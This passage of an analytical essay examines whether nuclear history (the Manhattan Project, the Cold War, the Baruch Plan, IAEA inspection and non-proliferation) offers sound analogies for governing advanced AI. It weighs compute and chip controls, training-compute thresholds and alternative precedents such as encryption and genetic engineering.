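Their account of AI as open and easy to copy is also only partly right. Chinese companies have published strong models, and the Modern War Institute credits open sourcing with much of AI's recent progress. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models secret. The size and cost of the data centers that Hendrycks and Khoja describe are hard to reconcile with Su and Jia's remark that the technical threshold is fairly low. Although using a published model is cheap, training a leading one requires an industrial plant, which makes AI more like nuclear technology in that respect than their table suggests.

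Su and Jia give two explanations for the popularity of nuclear analogies, which match the distinction between sincere and strategic use. The first is habit. Many scholars of AI and security, they write, including Michael Horowitz, Edward Geist and Kenneth Payne, spent years on nuclear questions and so compare the two without meaning to. This resembles Jervis's point that a person's career affects which precedents come to mind. But knowing a precedent well can also help a person see where it fails. Horowitz is an awkward example for this reason, since in June 2025 he and Lauren Kahn published *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

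The other explanation is that people choose the analogy deliberately. Su and Jia accuse American hawks of promoting the Cold War analogy to win support at home for a tougher line on China. That may be true, but Su and Jia have no private notes like the one Johnson wrote about Munich, and no evidence that the hawks held their views on China before they took up the analogy. A skeptic could make a similar charge against Su and Jia, since China's National Social Science Fund paid for their research and their conclusions suit a government that wants the chip controls lifted, but neither charge settles whether the analogy is sound.

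Su and Jia accuse the hawks of choosing a precedent for its effect on the audience, but their own remedy is open to the same criticism. Partly to calm the public, they suggest comparing AI to things that don't frighten people, such as the internet, biotechnology, electricity, the steam engine, food safety and aspartame. They say that needing so many comparisons shows how unusual AI is, which is reasonable. Electricity may be a good guide to how slowly AI will spread through the economy, but it is a poor guide to whether someone could use AI to make a weapon.

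### What produced the bomb

The Manhattan Project might be a good model for AI even if people choose it out of habit. That depends on why the project succeeded and whether the same causes are present in AI.

The Manhattan Project's leaders knew what they were trying to make. In 1941 a British committee of physicists estimated that about 25 pounds of the rare isotope uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. The design was difficult, but producing the material was the largest task, and more than 80 percent of the project's roughly $2 billion went to the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington. Money and labor could therefore speed up the work. AGI is much less well defined. In the collection that includes Fearon's paper, each author could define it separately. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes a marathon to spread AI through the economy rather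 than a sprint to a finish line. If that is more accurate, a crash program could reach its target with most of the work still to be done.

A supporter of the analogy could answer that AI now has an equivalent of Oak Ridge. Developers have improved their models partly by using more compute, the chips and processing power that train and run them, and more money buys more compute. The two cases are therefore similar in their causes, which is the best argument for an AI Manhattan Project. That argument would fail if more compute stopped producing better models.

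The Manhattan Project also needed the state, because no company would have spent $2 billion on a weapon with one possible customer. The army directed the work and the government owned the plants, although companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide built and ran them. Hendrycks and colleagues put the project's cost at 0.4 percent of US economic output, which matches its most expensive year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in capital spending for 2026, a larger share of US output. Some of that money goes abroad or to things other than AI, but the companies are not waiting for a government to pay. A state project might add security or direct the work toward public goals, but the case that it would supply missing money is weak.

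Fear of Germany also sped up the Manhattan Project, even though Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. Refugee scientists urged the American government to act because they thought Hitler might get one first. By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German research stayed small. American investigators learned this from papers captured in Strasbourg in November 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, when he heard that Germany had given up. Almost everyone else stayed, and the first test took place in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge drew a warning from this episode in *Are You Really in a Race?* (2022), and another from the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles.

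The same question arises with China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find that the case for racing rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who owns it, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. They model the racers' reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2.

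Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject those payoffs. Racing also makes losing control of AI or fighting a preventive war more likely, which would harm the winner too. A country's decision to race can cause its rival to race, so it cannot treat the rival's choice as fixed. They wrote in mid-2025 that they did not think a race to AGI was under way. In 1942 nobody in Washington could check what Germany was doing, so assuming the worst was defensible. A government today has a better chance of finding out what its rival is doing and influencing it.

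The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord draws a more careful lesson from the same history in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), which examines the project's secrecy and the spying that defeated it. The secrecy worked against Germany but failed against the Soviet Union, which was an ally at the time and had sympathizers inside Los Alamos. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it. The secrecy was itself a clue for the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

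Concluding either that secrecy works or that it never does would therefore be overlearning. Manhattan Project secrecy failed because a few insiders wanted to help a foreign government, and AI companies could have such insiders too. The consequences could be worse for AI companies, because someone who stole a model's weights could run it as soon as they had enough compute. After Fuchs handed over the bomb design, the Soviet Union still needed four years to make the plutonium and build the bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI labs "remarkably lax".

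### The Cold War analogy

AI policy is only one part of the argument over whether the United States and China are in a new cold war. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews how writers have justified the comparison and finds many ways to challenge it. Khong criticized the comparison in a 2019 article, *The US, China, and the Cold War Analogy*. Su and Jia cite him for three differences between the Cold War and the current rivalry. The Cold War divided the world between two powers, while power today is spread more widely. The Soviet and American blocs had almost no economic ties, but China and the United States depend on each other for trade, technology and supplies. The Soviet-American contest was also closer to zero-sum, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

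The historians Hal Brands and John Lewis Gaddis gave perhaps the best reply in *The New Cold War* (2021). They distinguish the Cold War, which grew out of particular circumstances, from cold wars in general, long rivalries that stop short of fighting. They put the rivalry between the United States and China in the general category, so the differences Khong lists do not refute them. Britain and Germany were important trading partners before they went to war in 1914, so trade does not rule out such a rivalry either.

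Supporters can also draw on only part of the precedent. The Modern War Institute lists several differences between AI and the bomb, yet still recommends Cold War writing on deterrence and escalation because no other body of strategic thought is as rich. The Hoover Institution (2026) notes that Washington negotiated arms limits with Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis, and calls for someone of Henry Kissinger's breadth to write about AI. These uses require two nuclear-armed rivals who distrust each other, as the United States and China do. But plans to isolate China as the West isolated the Soviet Union require a rival that is already largely outside the Western economy, which China is not.

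## Nuclear arms control and inspection as models for AI

The governments that raced to build the bomb later tried to limit it, and people who want states to restrain AI together mostly cite three precedents from those efforts. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but it failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognizes five nuclear-armed states, which promise to work toward disarmament, and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons.

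### The Baruch Plan and its lessons

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, how the world might control atomic energy. Their consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspectors could police national programs, because a country could do much of the work for a bomb under the cover of civilian power. They proposed that an international authority control uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, their proposal relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

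Bernard Baruch, the financier who took the plan to the United Nations that June, added swift penalties for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the bombs before setting up controls. The talks had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

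People have looked for lessons in this failure ever since. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published *The Baruch Plan* in 1972, hoping it would help the United States prepare for the second round of strategic arms talks with Moscow. Writers on AI now draw different lessons from the plan, partly because they disagree about why it failed.

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) dismiss Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause and the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for a global governing body as repeats of nuclear proposals that failed because they asked leading states to give up too much sovereignty. The campaign group ControlAI also attributes the failure to sovereignty, but concludes in *Cold War to Code War* that the designers of an AI agreement should make sovereignty easier to give up. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND attribute the failure to unfairness.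 As Hatz (2025) summarizes their argument in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and rivals will take the same view of any AI proposal that freezes one country's lead.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. The American and Soviet governments distrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world and expected different things from an agreement. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of reaching one. If they are right, removing one fault, such as unfairness, might not have saved the plan, and avoiding that fault might not be enough for an AI treaty to succeed.

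Kissinger and Allison also claim, too strongly, that no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, when Kissinger was his national security adviser. The counterexample is imperfect, since the United States had already developed such weapons and still had nuclear ones, but it shows how much a generalization like theirs depends on which cases a writer remembers.

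### Proposals for an AI agency

Kissinger and Allison proposed that President Biden and President Xi first discuss AI in person and set up an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists. An international agency comparable to the IAEA would come later. Kissinger had negotiated the first limits on strategic weapons with Moscow, and Jervis would expect such experience to bring the arms control precedent to mind. The essay does not mention Jervis, but Kissinger and Allison show some of the caution he wanted. "History is not a cookbook", they write, and they list three differences between AI and nuclear weapons: private companies lead AI development, its products are digital and hard to count, and it moves too quickly for long negotiations. Biden and Xi met that November. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, describes the result as a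 nebulous agreement to talk more.

Others have also proposed the IAEA as a model. When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer, he recommended an international institution, with the IAEA as a guide. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for a body on the scale of the IAEA, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has proposed an equivalent agency for AI.

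Nuclear arms control is an appealing model for AI because nuclear weapons spread less than feared. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Vermeer (2024) points out in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that only ten ever have, and one of them, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Whether an "IAEA for AI" could do as well depends on why the IAEA worked.

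### What made nuclear inspection possible

IAEA inspectors are essentially auditors. A country that has joined the NPT without nuclear weapons declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where. The inspectors compare its records with their own measurements, seal containers, leave cameras running between visits and swab surfaces for particles that would reveal secret enrichment. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as about enough for a first bomb, and tries to detect a loss of that size in time for governments to act.

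Nuclear inspection works because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, physical materials that are hard to produce in usable form. The same is partly true of AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities, but they accept that an advanced model also needs a finite physical input, chips. They estimate that the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power, so an agreement between the two governments would cover most of it.

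The inspectors can also check how far a country enriches its uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium that is 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while a bomb usually takes about 90 percent, so enrichment far beyond what a country's reactors need is a warning sign. AI has no such physical marker. As Klyman and Piliero observe, a model that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

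Countries that accepted inspection could also get help with reactors and fuel in return. Rich countries could offer something similar for AI, and Hatz describes one plan for this, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace". Member countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and keep chips from countries that stayed out. The plan is named after President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace program, which is only a partly encouraging precedent, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

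Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and Boudreaux and colleagues think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each country could destroy the other. The United States and China have no comparable understanding about AI. Chinese companies still publish the weights of strong models, which two governments committed to non-proliferation would be unlikely to allow.

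Two other differences that critics often raise seem less important. Private companies build AI, but private utilities also own many nuclear reactors, in Japan for example, and the IAEA inspects them under agreements with their governments. AI has had no Hiroshima to unite the world in fear, but Hiroshima did not unite it either, at least not quickly. The Baruch Plan failed the following year, and McNamara notes that a working non-proliferation framework took about 25 years to negotiate and put in place.

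Even with these advantages, inspectors missed a good deal. Iraq passed inspections of its declared material in the 1980s while running a large secret enrichment program, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. An AI agency would have the further problem that copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, whereas an auditor can notice missing plutonium.

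### Chips as the new uranium

Most of the AI proposals therefore concentrate on compute. In 2024, Girish Sastry and colleagues made a detailed case for controlling it. They borrowed the logic of controlling an input that everyone needs, but Hatz reports that they did not claim that chips closely resemble uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and the release of a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

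The United States already does this without a treaty, but Chinese companies could still rent the restricted chips from data centers in other countries. BIS (2026), a Commerce Department bureau, says its rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, should stop companies from getting around the limits on shipping chips this way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that exporters need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

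A bomb maker needs uranium in hand, but an AI developer can use chips remotely in somebody else's data center. This makes compute harder to keep from a buyer but easier to take back, because the data center's owner can cut off a customer, while a supplier can't cut off the use of uranium it has already delivered. The rule also removes the export classification for model weights, which was left over from the January 2025 rule that Washington never enforced, so American policy now depends even more on controlling chips.

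A bigger difference is how much of the material a developer needs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent gains in what models can do. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold California's AI safety law uses to decide which models count as frontier models.

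Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, warned the same day that regulators who use this threshold can miss capable models, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25.

A limit on training compute can quickly become outdated. By a rough calculation, 760 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that reaching a given level of capability takes about six times less training compute each year. After two years at that rate, the same chips could match the result of the ten-year run in under four months. Better designs have also reduced the amount of plutonium in a bomb, but far more slowly, and the IAEA has been able to use much the same quantities for decades.

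Chips still matter because researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, halving compute without changing labor would slow progress by about 27 percent. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favors regulating the compute that companies use for research. McCandlish also still considers compute an important basis for AI development. Chip controls might therefore slow the leading developers, even though they would do less and less to stop others from reaching the level the leaders had reached a year earlier.

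Limits on research compute also lack a clear warning sign, because the same chips can train a more powerful model, test its safety or answer customers' questions. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which AI work should be limited, a distinction that enrichment levels provide for uranium. They would rather count some harmless work as dangerous than count dangerous work as harmless, and they worry that companies will relabel their activities to escape the limit.

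Inspectors could instead look inside the companies. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed outside evaluators from several organizations and give them about the same access as its own risk assessors. This is closer to the IAEA's daily work than counting chips is. But the evaluators would be there at the company's invitation, without the treaty authority that IAEA inspectors have.

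### Horowitz and Kahn's objections

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Kahn directly attack the whole approach. They ask what made non-proliferation work and whether the same conditions hold for AI. Jervis accused decision-makers of neglecting this kind of question, though the paper, unlike Su and Jia's article, never mentions him.

They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is a weapon. AI also has no input that suppliers can reliably withhold. They describe the non-proliferation regime as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials", and a cartel fails if buyers can go elsewhere. Smugglers have already moved advanced chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for such chips. Finally, they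 argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes how others treat that country, whereas AI's strategic value increases by degrees.

The argument about inputs is the strongest, and Kaplan's figures have since strengthened it. But Horowitz and Kahn make the nuclear cartel sound tighter than it was. Many countries mine uranium, and Pakistan built its enrichment plant with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Non-proliferation mostly delayed determined states and made the bomb more expensive for them. Horowitz and Kahn think export controls can do much the same for AI, by gaining time.

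Their point about strategic value leaves out a possibility that worries many supporters of an AI agency, that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage. They concede this could happen but set it aside as ambiguous and unproven. Someone who thinks it is likely has a reason to want stricter controls, regardless of how useful today's AI is.

They recommend standards bodies and regulators, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration, instead of an IAEA. These are precedents too. Airlines want common safety standards because their planes have to land in other countries, and it isn't obvious that AI companies have as strong a reason to cooperate.

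### Uses that need less resemblance

Hatz thinks critics like these overlook many of the comparison's uses. She reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and found that many do not propose copying a nuclear institution. Some borrow concepts for thinking about rivalry, some look for warnings, and some cite bold early nuclear proposals to widen the range of options people will consider for AI. She argues that none of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike. Hatz does not cite Jervis, so whether his criticism applies to these uses is a separate question.

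McNamara suggests borrowing "graduated reciprocation in tension reduction", a Cold War idea in which one side makes a voluntary concession and tries to persuade the other to match it. He thinks the European Union could go first. The idea requires rivals who distrust each other, but their technology need not resemble the bomb. The term "arms race" is riskier to borrow. Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree it does not describe AI competition as a whole, yet leaders keep using it, and McNamara thinks this intensifies the competition. Jervis's point about ambiguous evidence applies here, since a government that believes it is in an arms race is more likely to see a rival's new data center as a military threat.

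Warnings are more open to Jervis's criticism, and Hatz groups together two kinds that need different support. Some writers find that nuclear inspection worked for reasons that don't apply to AI, and warn against copying it. As Hatz says, this warning rests entirely on the differences between the two cases, which is the kind of reasoning Jervis would have wanted. Others warn that an AI version of the Baruch Plan would fail because the original did. That is an ordinary historical analogy, and people who draw it without comparing the causes in each case are making the mistake Jervis described.

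Zaidi and Dafoe show how to use such a case more carefully. They list many ways in which the 1940s are a poor guide to AI, including the recent war, the visible destruction of two cities and state control of the technology. They also warn that the episode is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed its course. They therefore advise readers to study how the people involved took in information, formed beliefs and chose strategies, rather than rely mainly on how the episode ended.

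Zaidi and Dafoe found that proposals which would normally look naive can become official policy when a new technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics seems to be in crisis. Influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly on the bomb. Jervis objected to judging from one case how common something is, but that objection hardly applies to this use of the plan, because one case is enough to refute the claim that no leading power would ever propose sharing control of its most dangerous technology. The plan cannot show that such a proposal would be sincere or that rivals would accept it, and Zaidi and Dafoe found that support for international control was often "tenuous and cynical".

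### More than one precedent

Jervis thought people who knew more cases would be slower to seize on one. Vermeer's RAND report adds three other technologies to the nuclear example. He chose all four because they differ from one another and because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
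| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The US government paid for the early internet and then let private engineers set its standards. Vermeer considers this close to a best case, but the internet's founders did not face obvious dangers to human safety. Genetic engineering did look dangerous, and in the 1970s its researchers voluntarily stopped certain experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. Vermeer attributes their success to a small community with a narrow technical question. By 2018 the field was larger and more divided, and it failed to stop a Chinese scientist from creating the first gene-edited babies. The 2023 call for a pause in AI development lacked the consensus of the 1970s, and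 even many of its signers ignored it.

Encryption is the most useful addition, because it involved trying to stop software from spreading. For about two decades the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined foreign users got it anyway, American companies lost business, and the weakened versions made for export left security holes that lasted for years. Vermeer concludes that governments should be wary of any plan that depends on controlling the distribution of software or model weights, a lesson that someone who knew only the nuclear case could easily miss.

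Four cases picked by one analyst are still a small sample, and yes-or-no answers leave out a lot of detail. The cases are useful mainly because they let Vermeer say when each precedent would apply. The nuclear model may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, genetic engineering may be the better guide. The same capability can fit both descriptions at different times. If Epoch AI's estimate holds and a model takes 10^26 operations to train this year, an equally capable model will take about 200 times fewer in three years. An agency that inspects large data centers could oversee the first model but miss the second.
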